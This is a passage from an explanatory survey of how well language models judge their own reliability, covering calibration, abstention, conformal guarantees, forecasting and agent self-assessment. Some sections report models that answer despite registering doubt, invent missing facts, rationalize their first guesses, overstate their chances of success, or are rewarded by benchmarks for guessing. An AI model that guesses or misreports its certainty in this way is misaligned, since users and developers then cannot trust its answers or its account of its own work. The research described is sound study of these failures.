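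Trivia and Natural Questions are similar domains. In Azizian's experiments, their probes were the most similar of any pair and transferred well. That work used different models and a different signal, but the contrast suggests that a confidence ranking can carry over between two similar sets of questions even when they need different cutoffs.

A developer can repair the cutoff by grading some new answers and rescaling the confidence scores. Errors in how the scores rank answers are harder to fix because, as Rabanser points out, they remain after any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order.

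### From company filings to tweets

In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well abstention works as text becomes less like the training data. The task was to extract the names of people, organisations and places from a sentence. They trained a small Qwen model (half a billion parameters) on about a thousand sentences from agreements filed with the US financial regulator. They tested it on about 300 sentences each from similar filings, financial news and tweets on general topics.

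One of the researchers' confidence signals was the probability of each name, averaged over its tokens. They gave each sentence the confidence of its least certain name, or the probability of the whole output when the model found no names. A sentence counted as wrong if it contained any error.

| | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with an error | 34.3% | 58.8% | about 95% |
| Errors among the most trusted sentences | below 2% at 40% coverage | about 15–25% at low coverage | no usefully large clean group |
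| AUROC, probability of the name | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| AUROC, probability of the whole output | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| AUROC, agreement among five samples | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The first two rows count sentences, while the AUROC figures are based on rankings of individual names. Abstention seems to solve nearly the whole problem in the home domain, still helps a good deal on news, and hardly helps on tweets.

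The failure on tweets has more to do with the number of errors than with the confidence signal. Ranking names by their probability worked slightly better on tweets than on news. But the model made errors in 95% of the tweets, so only about 15 of the 300 were entirely right. Even a perfect signal could have avoided errors only by limiting coverage to those 5%. At 40% coverage, or 120 tweets, at least 105 would have contained an error.

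Many of the trusted 40% of sentences from the filings may have contained no names to find. The model found only about 102 of the 295 names in the filings, yet about 196 of the 299 sentences had no error. Each correct sentence with a name in it accounts for at least one of those 102, so at least 94 of the correct sentences contained no names. The gain was much smaller for the names themselves. Dropping the least trusted fifth raised the share that were right from 40.5% to about 49%. The tweets contained twice as many names per sentence as the filings, which left fewer easy cases. Some of the difference between the domains therefore comes from how often there was anything to extract.

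The probability of the whole output had the highest AUROC of any signal on filings, the original domain, and the lowest on tweets, so a developer who chose a signal by its performance on filings would have picked the worst one for tweets. Zheng and colleagues attribute this reversal to the output format. The model writes its answer with a fixed pattern of brackets and labels, and those tokens have a probability near 1 in any domain, which makes the signal less sensitive to uncertainty about the name.

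Agreement among samples had the lowest calibration error in all three domains, but calibration error is an average. On news and tweets, accuracy dropped among the names with the highest agreement, where it should have been best. The model kept picking out prominent capitalised words in all five samples. Capital letters are a decent cue to names in formal documents, but the model relied on them just as consistently where they didn't work.

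These are very small models, and the three sets differ in topic, period and labelling as well as style. A version with 1.5 billion parameters made errors in 86% of the tweets, so abstention might be more useful with a much larger model.

### What a statistical guarantee promises

Some methods guarantee a limit on errors. Many are forms of *conformal prediction*, which uses a set of graded examples to choose a cutoff. Suppose a developer wants to show no more than 30% of a model's wrong answers and has 99 wrong answers with confidence scores. The developer sets the cutoff at the 30th highest score and shows only answers that score above it. A new wrong answer passes only if it ranks in the top 30 of the 100, which has a 30% chance of happening if every rank is equally likely. The guarantee holds even if the confidence signal is poor, though the cutoff will then also reject many right answers.

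The reasoning depends on the new answer being equally likely to have any rank, which requires the graded and new examples to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. This condition holds when a developer grades a random sample of a system's questions and later questions come from the same source. If the graded examples are filings and the new ones are tweets, the condition fails, because wrong answers about tweets may systematically score higher than wrong answers about filings.

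Guarantees can also cover different quantities. In the ten-question example with a cutoff of 65%, the one error shown is 10% of all questions, 17% of the answers shown and 25% of the wrong answers. A guarantee that "the error rate" is below 20% could hold for the first two measures but not the third.

For most users, the share of shown answers that are wrong matters most. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, provide a guarantee for it. Their method takes a list of *K* possible cutoffs and counts the errors among the *n* graded answers that pass each one. It then adds a margin for bad luck:

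upper limit = observed error rate + √(ln(*K*/δ) / 2*n*)

The method chooses the most permissive cutoff whose upper limit on selective risk is below the target. The true selective risk is then below the target with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose there are 20 possible cutoffs, δ is 0.05, and 25 of the 500 answers that pass a cutoff are wrong. The observed error rate is 5% and the margin is 7.7 points, so the developer can promise an error rate below 13%. If no cutoff qualifies, the method reports that it cannot meet the target.

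The proof requires the developer to fix the list of cutoffs before looking at the graded answers and to divide δ among them. The algorithm printed in the paper does neither, so the theorem doesn't cover it as written. The proof also assumes that graded and future questions come from the same distribution, and the method includes no way to handle a change of domain.

Azizian and colleagues tested how a conformal cutoff performs on a new task. They trained probes on six tasks, chose a cutoff meant to accept at most 30% of wrong answers, and applied it to a seventh. They also tried a variant designed for many tasks, which assumes a new task is like a random draw from the same pool as the old ones.

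| Method | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default cutoff | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal cutoff | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Variant for many tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The standard method met the target on average, but in the worst fifth of cases it accepted 47% or more of the wrong answers. The variant accepted less than 30% of the wrong answers in at least 80% of cases, but it also rejected three quarters of the right answers.

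A system that meets this kind of target may still give users mostly wrong answers. Suppose it accepts 25% of wrong answers and 56% of right ones, the averages for the standard method. If 20% of the model's answers are wrong, about 10% of the accepted ones will be wrong. If 95% are wrong, as with the tweets, about 89% of the accepted ones will be wrong.

### Unusual questions and wrong answers

Zheng and colleagues suggest first checking whether the input is too far from the training data, and using the confidence signal only if it isn't. They didn't build such a check. It would probably have flagged the tweets, but it can miss wrong answers to questions that resemble the training data.

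Mishra and colleagues tested their medical probes on 84 questions that members of the public had posted online. These were further from the training questions than either of the other exams by every surface measure. Yet in the two larger models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.70, well above their results on MedMCQA. A filter based on this distance would have rejected the forum questions and accepted MedMCQA, where the probe failed.

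A model can also answer familiar-looking questions wrongly. A filter for unusual input would probably have accepted the car-wash question and the questions that gave common words a new meaning.

Whether a text is "unusual" also depends on whether it is compared with the language model's training data or the probe's. Perplexity measures how far a text is from what the language model learned, while a probe may have been trained on only a few hundred examples of one task. A plain biology question is ordinary for the model but unlike anything in the training data of a probe trained on trivia.

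Another approach is to test for a drop in accuracy across a whole batch of questions. Rabanser describes a "suitability filter" that compares a model's outputs on test data with its outputs on users' data and raises an alarm if accuracy seems to have fallen by more than an acceptable margin. The filter doesn't require graded answers from the users' data. It can alert a developer that the model has become unreliable in a domain, but it can't identify which answers are wrong.

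Such a test works only if the outputs change when accuracy does. In the earlier example of surnames ending in -kov, accuracy was 90% in the first group and 30% in the second, but the questions and the outputs were the same in both, so no test that relies on them could have detected the difference.

Grading some of the new answers would reveal such a failure. With a single fixed cutoff, the formula above gives a margin of 10 percentage points for 150 graded answers at δ = 0.05. A failure as large as the one in the second group would show up much sooner, since about seven of the first ten answers would be wrong.

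## Whether models lower their confidence on harder and less predictable tasks

Even if a model can't identify which of its answers are wrong, a good estimate of how often it will be wrong on a given kind of task would still help developers and users. If it estimated its accuracy at 60% for football results and 95% for capital cities, a user would know to check the football predictions. Researchers have tested whether models can make such estimates, using events that nobody can predict well and tasks that models often fail.

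### People and chatbots on the same questions

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with paid volunteers in five studies. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The studies are still useful because they measured calibration and discrimination in both people and models.

The first study had 502 Americans, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard predict the winners of National Football League games in the 2023–24 season. They gave a confidence for each game and then estimated how many of that week's predictions would be right. ChatGPT estimated that 67.1% of its predictions would be right, and 66.4% were. But its confidence in individual games had an AUROC of 0.55, which is indistinguishable from chance with only 134 predictions. People estimated 58.7% and got 60.6% right, with an AUROC of 0.52.

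ChatGPT's estimate of its score hardly changed from week to week, though its actual score varied a lot. A constant estimate of two thirds would have been just as accurate.

Even a perfect forecaster can show low discrimination in a domain like this. Suppose the stronger team has a 60% chance of winning in half of the games and a 74% chance in the other half. A forecaster who knew these chances exactly would always pick the stronger team, would be right 67% of the time and would be perfectly calibrated. Upsets would still happen in both groups, so the AUROC would be only 0.58, and no forecaster could do better because the remaining uncertainty is luck. ChatGPT's 0.55 might therefore mean that it judged individual games poorly, or that the stronger team's chances varied too little between games for any forecaster to score much higher.

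The Oscars gave a similar result. The day before the 2024 ceremony, Gemini 1.0 Ultra predicted the winners of nine awards in each of 15 runs. Its average estimate of its own score was 6.13, which matched its actual average, but its AUROC was 0.58. ChatGPT-3.5 slightly overestimated its score (5.83 against an actual 5.20) and had an AUROC of 0.75. The 106 people estimated 4.29 on average, scored 3.65 and had an AUROC of 0.58. Every run covered the same nine awards, so one surprise winner could have changed these figures considerably.

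The next two studies asked about the players' own performance. In one, 164 people and two chatbots guessed what 20 quick sketches showed, with each chatbot playing 30 times. In the other, 110 people and four chatbots answered 22 trivia questions about whether a number was above or below a given value, with each chatbot playing 100 times.

| | Right | Expected before | Estimated after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
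| **Sketches (20)** | | | | |
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 0.79 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.74 |
| **Trivia (22)** | | | | |
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 |

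Gemini's result on the sketches was the reverse of ChatGPT's on football. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14, but its confidence still tended to be higher for the sketches it got right.

Neither the people nor the models learned the correct answers during these rounds, so their only new evidence was the experience of playing. In the sketch game, people's average error in estimating their score fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36, while ChatGPT's rose from 1.47 to 3.67. After playing trivia, people were too pessimistic and expected a lower score than they would have got by tossing a coin, while the two Claude models' estimates improved. In the fifth study, on 30 questions about an unnamed university, estimates by people and Haiku improved a little, and those by the other three models got worse.

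Cash and colleagues conclude that the models largely failed to learn from experience, perhaps because models, unlike people, can't sense how hard it was to come up with an answer. Their conclusion fits ChatGPT and Gemini quite well, but Haiku improved both times.

### Prediction markets and share prices

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested newer models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on elections, sports results and other events. All the questions were settled in October or November 2025, after the models' training data ended.

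| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 74% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67% | 79% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66% | 82% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 80% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 74% | 69% |

Every model was overconfident, by 5 to 16 points, and none separated its good forecasts from its bad ones very well. These figures imply that average confidence was only about 2 to 7 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

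Nel also reports a much worse calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 and concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration. That figure is probably an artefact of the prompt, which required models to answer yes or no and then give their confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave more than 50% on 299 of the 300 questions, though only 40% of the events happened. Answering "yes" that often would have made it right about 40% of the time, but it was right 65% of the time, so it was evidently giving its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. If so, it was overconfident by 15 points, slightly less than Qwen3.

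Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instruction, so its Brier score is more meaningful. It scored 0.227, only slightly better than the 0.240 from assigning every event a 40% probability.

Opus appears to have been suitably cautious about one unpredictable subject but not another, though both groups of questions are tiny. On cryptocurrency, it got only 4 of 11 questions right, but its Brier score was 0.240, a little better than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. Its average confidence in the seven wrong answers therefore can't have been above about 61%. On bets about whether someone would say a particular word, it got 10 of 19 right and had a Brier score of 0.357, so it was far too confident.

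Share prices are even harder to predict. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked 15 models for the chance that a stock's next daily return would fall within various ranges, using 100 combinations of stock and date. The models' Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216. A forecaster who knew only the recent spread of returns and assumed they follow a bell curve would expect a score of about 0.205. Other information would have helped little, so the models had little room to differ in accuracy.

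The models differed much more in how consistent their probabilities were. In one example, a model put 40% on a stock falling slightly, 38% on it rising slightly and 82% on one or the other, when the last figure should have been 78%. Someone betting at those odds could make money whatever the stock did. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, which ranged from about 0.2 cents for the best model to 20 cents for the worst. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could raise it tenfold. So a model can score respectably in an unpredictable domain even when its probabilities contradict each other.

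*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four models on all 104 matches. The models made much the same predictions and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports that training on prediction-market data and using larger models had narrowed the gap between language models and superforecasters, the strongest human forecasters, in 2025 but had not closed it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a projection that models would catch up around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The projection only extends a straight line through earlier scores.

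### Predicting success at programming

When a model estimates its chance of solving a programming task, the uncertainty is mostly about its own ability. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate this chance for 1,140 short Python tasks before writing any code. All the models were overconfident, though most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. More capable Claude models gave better estimates, but the researchers saw no such trend among Llama or GPT models.

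They then tested whether the models would become more cautious after failing. Each model received nine job offers in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct program earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve exactly half of them on average, and ran 512 of these sequences. After each attempt, the model saw whether it had succeeded, and its prompt kept the whole history.

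A model that simply counted its failures would soon have put its chance of success at 50%, but none of the models lowered their estimates that far. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, kept accepting too many jobs and roughly broke even. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat but became much more selective, accepting about half the jobs by the fifth offer. Its profits rose even though it was no better at predicting which tasks it could solve.

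This is possible because a model that can rank tasks to some degree profits from that ability only if it declines some of them. Suppose a model accepts the half of the tasks it rates highest and solves 65% of those. It earns an average of 15 cents per task offered, whereas it would earn nothing by accepting them all. Sonnet's ranking was already usable, but to benefit from it, Sonnet had to lower its estimate of its overall chance of success.

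The prompt partly explains this result, since it told models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence and to "be more judicious in the future". Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning in this experiment to stop them from solving a task before estimating their chances of success.

A model can attempt about the right proportion of questions but still choose poorly which ones to attempt. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-4B to decide whether to attempt a mathematics question or pass it to a stronger model. One version attempted 82.4% of the questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve in at least one of five tries. Yet only 79.0% of its decisions were right, compared with the 81.8% that would have been right if it had attempted every question.

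Models are also poor at predicting how they will behave across a whole test. *Strangers to Themselves* compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that the correlation between models' predictions of their own behaviour and their actual behaviour was 0.04 when they saw a description of the test, 0.19 when they saw their own past results and 0.24 when they saw the exact questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it predicted the other models' behaviour from their past results, so models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour.

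### Agents that judge their own work

Longer tasks give a model more evidence about how it is doing. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified and asked for a new confidence estimate after every action, for up to 70 actions. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they failed. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

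In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a model attempted 100 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro. A second copy of the model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. The table compares the average estimates with the share of problems solved.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
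|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Review of the finished code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Review with instructions to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Gemini's estimates of the chance that its code would work averaged 99% beforehand and 77% once the code was finished. In fact, 22% of the code worked.

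The falling estimates in the middle carried little information, even though they look like growing self-awareness. Claude's average confidence fell past its true success rate, and it fell slightly more on the problems Claude solved than on those it failed. The average then jumped back to 61% once there was finished code to look at. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.64 for every model at every stage. With only 100 problems, the differences between stages could easily be chance.

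Asking a different model beforehand wouldn't have helped much. For 87% of the problems, all three models made the same prediction about whether an attempt would succeed, and only 13% of those predictions were right.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made the estimates more accurate, but GPT's confidence fell by almost the same amount on code that worked (11 points) as on code that didn't (12 points). A developer could have got the same benefit by subtracting a constant from every estimate. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on the broken code, which would mean they got better at telling it from working code, but the samples were too small to be sure.

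### The hard–easy effect

Models usually lower their estimated chance of success when tasks get harder. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested three models on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer terminal, such as configuring a server or repairing a program. Before starting, each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. The estimates in the table are calculated from the paper's success rates and overconfidence figures.

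| Model | Success, easier set | Estimate, easier set | Success, harder set | Estimate, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

The models' estimates fell roughly 80–90% as much as their success rates did, so the estimates reflected the greater difficulty of the second set fairly well. Overconfidence grew by only 2 or 3 points. The larger problem was that the estimates were already too high on the first set, particularly for the two small models.

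Some estimates seem to depend more on the task than on the model attempting it. On one task, Qwen and GLM both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM, which is about 80 times larger, solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, but Qwen never did. Qwen's estimate was closer on another task, where it predicted an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts.

*HyperLens* (2026) found that confidence in the later layers of Qwen2.5-7B was lower on hard mathematics and coding tasks than on easy ones. The gap was much smaller for general questions.

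Psychologists have long known that people's confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. They call the result the *hard–easy effect*: people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. A simple formula shows why. Suppose a model's average confidence *c* depends on its true accuracy *a* like this:

*c* = *k* + *s* · *a*

Here *k* is a constant and *s* is how strongly confidence responds to difficulty. Overconfidence is then

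*c* − *a* = *k* − (1 − *s*) · *a*

If *s* is below 1, this grows as accuracy falls. With *k* at 35 points and *s* at 0.5, for example:

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90% | 80% | −10 points |
| Medium questions | 60% | 65% | +5 points |
| Hard questions | 30% | 50% | +20 points |

The model lowers its confidence at every step, but only half as much as it should.

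*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 11 models. Across several sets of questions, confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from law school admission tests and mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, but these sets differ in much more than difficulty.

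To vary only the difficulty, the researchers built a test called LifeEval. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age and guesses the age at which that person will die. It also states its confidence that the guess will be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true probability, so the researchers could check the stated confidence without waiting for actual deaths or relying on a few guesses that might be right by luck.

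For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 points and confidence by only 46, so *s* was about 0.56.

The hard questions here are hard because death is unpredictable, and no amount of extra knowledge would make a guess reliably accurate to within a year. The question also states the margin, so the models had the information they needed to adjust their confidence.

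Michael and colleagues found that models varied widely in how much their overconfidence rose with difficulty, a measure that corresponds roughly to 1 − *s*. It averaged 0.17 for five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.73 for six ordinary chat models. It was almost exactly 1 for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence barely responded to the margin. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05, which shows that the hard–easy effect can be very small in a language model. The comparison between the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the chat models included some older and smaller ones and the prompt asked all 11 models to think step by step.

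The effect doesn't always mean a forecaster has made a mistake. Someone who gets 60% of questions right but can't tell the hard ones from the easy ones should give 60% confidence every time, and will then look overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones. Michael and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes less than accuracy does. On LifeEval the difficulty was easy to see, so missing information is a less convincing explanation there.

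Other questions are harder than they look. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models problems from a graduate economics exam and had them rate each one's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. Adding a red herring lowered scores most on the problems the models had rated as easy. This is partly expected, because a model can't lose many marks on problems it was already getting wrong. But a low difficulty rating didn't mean that a model would resist a misleading cue.

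## What slower reasoning, training and outside evidence add

Most of the confidence signals in earlier sections are taken from a model just before or after it gives a fast answer. A developer can try to improve on them by having the model reason first, training it to report its confidence, or checking its answer against an outside source. Reasoning can bring up facts the model stored but didn't use, and training can teach it to report uncertainty it already represents internally. Neither reasoning nor this training can supply information the model never learned, such as a particular person's birthday or a definition that appears only in one contract.

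### How written steps help and mislead

A model reads the steps it has already written before producing the next one, so writing them out can bring a conflict to light. If a model begins the car-wash question by writing that the car has to be at the car wash, that sentence competes with the familiar link between short distances and walking. Similarly, a model that adds 147 and 255 column by column doesn't have to guess the carry.

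A model can also write steps that rationalize an answer it had already reached. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed models' activations towards a wrong answer, the models sometimes invented false premises to support it and sometimes stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

Researchers can look for this in ordinary use by measuring the probability of the final answer after each step. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found that in ordinary chat models this probability barely moved on most tasks, which suggests that the steps mainly justified the first answer. The probability rose clearly in models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model. In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, it often stayed flat too, except on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model that already knows the answer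 has little to gain from the steps, so a flat probability isn't always a bad sign.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly kept their first answer when their initial belief was strong. That does no harm when the belief is right. But strong misleading associations also produce strong initial beliefs, so reasoning may be least likely to correct the errors that are hardest to detect.

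More reasoning can make a guess look like knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes how gpt-oss-20b answered a question about a date. The model first wrote "maybe in 2005", then wrote that it was fairly sure, and was wrong. Models in the study recalled or made up details that fitted their first guess, and when they reasoned for longer, the wrong answer tended to appear earlier in the text. If a model never learned a date, further reasoning only adds text that agrees with the guess.

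### Calibration after reasoning

Whether reasoning improves calibration depends on which confidence signal is measured. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning improved the calibration of stated confidence. Qwen3 was much better calibrated in its thinking mode than in its non-thinking mode. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three examples of slow reasoning, so the benefit doesn't require special training.

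*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared confidence signals in models that answer questions about images, using 16 combinations of model and question set. In most of them, reasoning made the probability the model assigned to its answer tokens less well calibrated. For InternVL3-9B on mathematics problems, the calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200. Agreement among repeated answers became better calibrated with reasoning in all 16 combinations. The answer's probability was the best-calibrated signal in 13 combinations without reasoning, while agreement was the best in 13 with it.

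A short calculation suggests why the two signals moved in opposite directions. The probability that a reasoning model gives an answer *a* to a question *x* is

*p*(*a* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*r* | *x*) · *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*), summed over the possible chains of reasoning *r*

Suppose six out of ten reasoning chains end in "so the answer is B" and four end in "so the answer is C". Whichever chain the model writes, the answer token gets a probability near 1, but that is only the last factor in the formula. The uncertainty is in which chain the model writes, and only repeated sampling reveals the six-to-four split. A developer who turns on reasoning may therefore need to measure confidence by repeated sampling instead of by the answer token's probability.

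### Reasoning and questions without an answer

A model can state its confidence accurately and still answer when it should decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. A model could abstain by saying that it didn't know, asking for the weight or pointing out that it was missing. The researchers made more questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question.

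The researchers then compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models from which developers had built them. On questions where they should have abstained, the reasoning versions did so 24% less often on average. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made the models more accurate. When a question lacked necessary information, the models often invented it. One of them, s1.1, became more accurate as the researchers raised its reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

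The written reasoning often expressed doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports similar cases, in which reasoning models registered internally that a problem had no solution but answered anyway. Reasoning had brought up the relevant information in these cases, but the models didn't act on it. Simple instructions may be part of the remedy, since Kirichenko and colleagues got both kinds of model to abstain more by describing when not to answer.

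The size of the drop is uncertain. A small language model classified which replies were abstentions, and it matched human labels 88% of the time. The researchers also cut off reasoning at the limit and forced a final answer, which could have discouraged a model from abstaining. The two models tested date from early 2025, so the results may not hold for all later ones.

In *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with unanswerable questions about videos, reasoning improved abstention in Gemini 2.5 Flash by 4 to 13 points but reduced it in Qwen3-VL under the standard prompt. A smaller reasoning budget hardly changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration. The paper concludes that the effect of reasoning depends on how developers trained it.

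### Doubt during the reasoning

A developer could look in a model's reasoning for any doubts that its answer omits, but the wording alone is a weak guide to the answer's accuracy. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models and found that training models to think made them acknowledge uncertainty more often. These acknowledgements often didn't predict whether the answer was right. In other cases they tended to accompany wrong answers, as expressions of doubt should, but a user can't rely on a warning that works only some of the time.

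Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, used a model's probabilities, without the words it wrote, to predict whether its answer was right. At each token they computed the entropy of the model's predictions, how evenly probability was split between the chosen token and all the others, and how sensitive the chosen token's probability was to small changes in the model's parameters. They computed these three quantities for both the next token and the model's eventual answer, which gave six curves for each solution. They described each curve by its average level early, midway and late, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A classifier made the prediction from these 30 numbers.

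On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the simpler of the two classifiers had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.81 for all five models. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. The first 300 tokens were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.80, so a system could in principle stop a bad solution early, though 300 tokens may cover most of a short solution.

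The method was less reliable on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems. It reached 0.80 for Llama 3.1 but only 0.52, close to chance, for the smallest Qwen model. The models had between half a billion and 8 billion parameters. The curves seem to contain information that a fast answer doesn't, because they record how the calculation went. But the researchers trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of problem, so they haven't shown that a classifier trained on one subject would work on another.

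### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Reasoning models that register doubt and answer anyway may have learned to do so because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know" and don't penalize wrong answers. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always guesses, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong on average, so it scores 70, compared with 60 if it admits what it doesn't know. With a penalty of three points per error, guessing would score 70 − 90 = −20, while admitting what it doesn't know would still score 60.

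This happens with real models too. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on the factual test SimpleQA. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

They also showed how accuracy scores can discourage a useful safeguard. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice, and each abstained when it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table's shares of wrong answers are calculated from the paper's scores.

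| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but all four models would have dropped on a leaderboard that counts right answers.

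Kalai and colleagues also tested their proposal to state the scoring rule in the question. When they told the models that abstaining would earn half credit, the models scored better even without the check. On a scale where an error cancels out a right answer, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. GPT-5 evidently had some usable signal of uncertainty that it hadn't been using. With penalties of three or nine points per error, though, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

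The experiment shows that the usual scores penalize a method that reduces errors. It doesn't show whether a model trained under different scoring would guess less, because testing that requires changing the reward in training.

### A reward for stating the true probability

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many questions, a program scores its responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so it has the same flaw as the benchmarks. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* with its answer and subtracted a Brier score from the reward:

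reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the chance of a correct answer is *p*, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is a penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but 0.20 if it states 100%. A model that states its true probability averages *p*², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

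Both terms are necessary. A reward based only on the Brier score would be highest for answers whose correctness the model was sure about, including an obviously wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero. The same problem returns, even with the correctness term, if the Brier score is replaced with the logarithmic score, another common way to grade probabilities. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 50% would then receive 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero.

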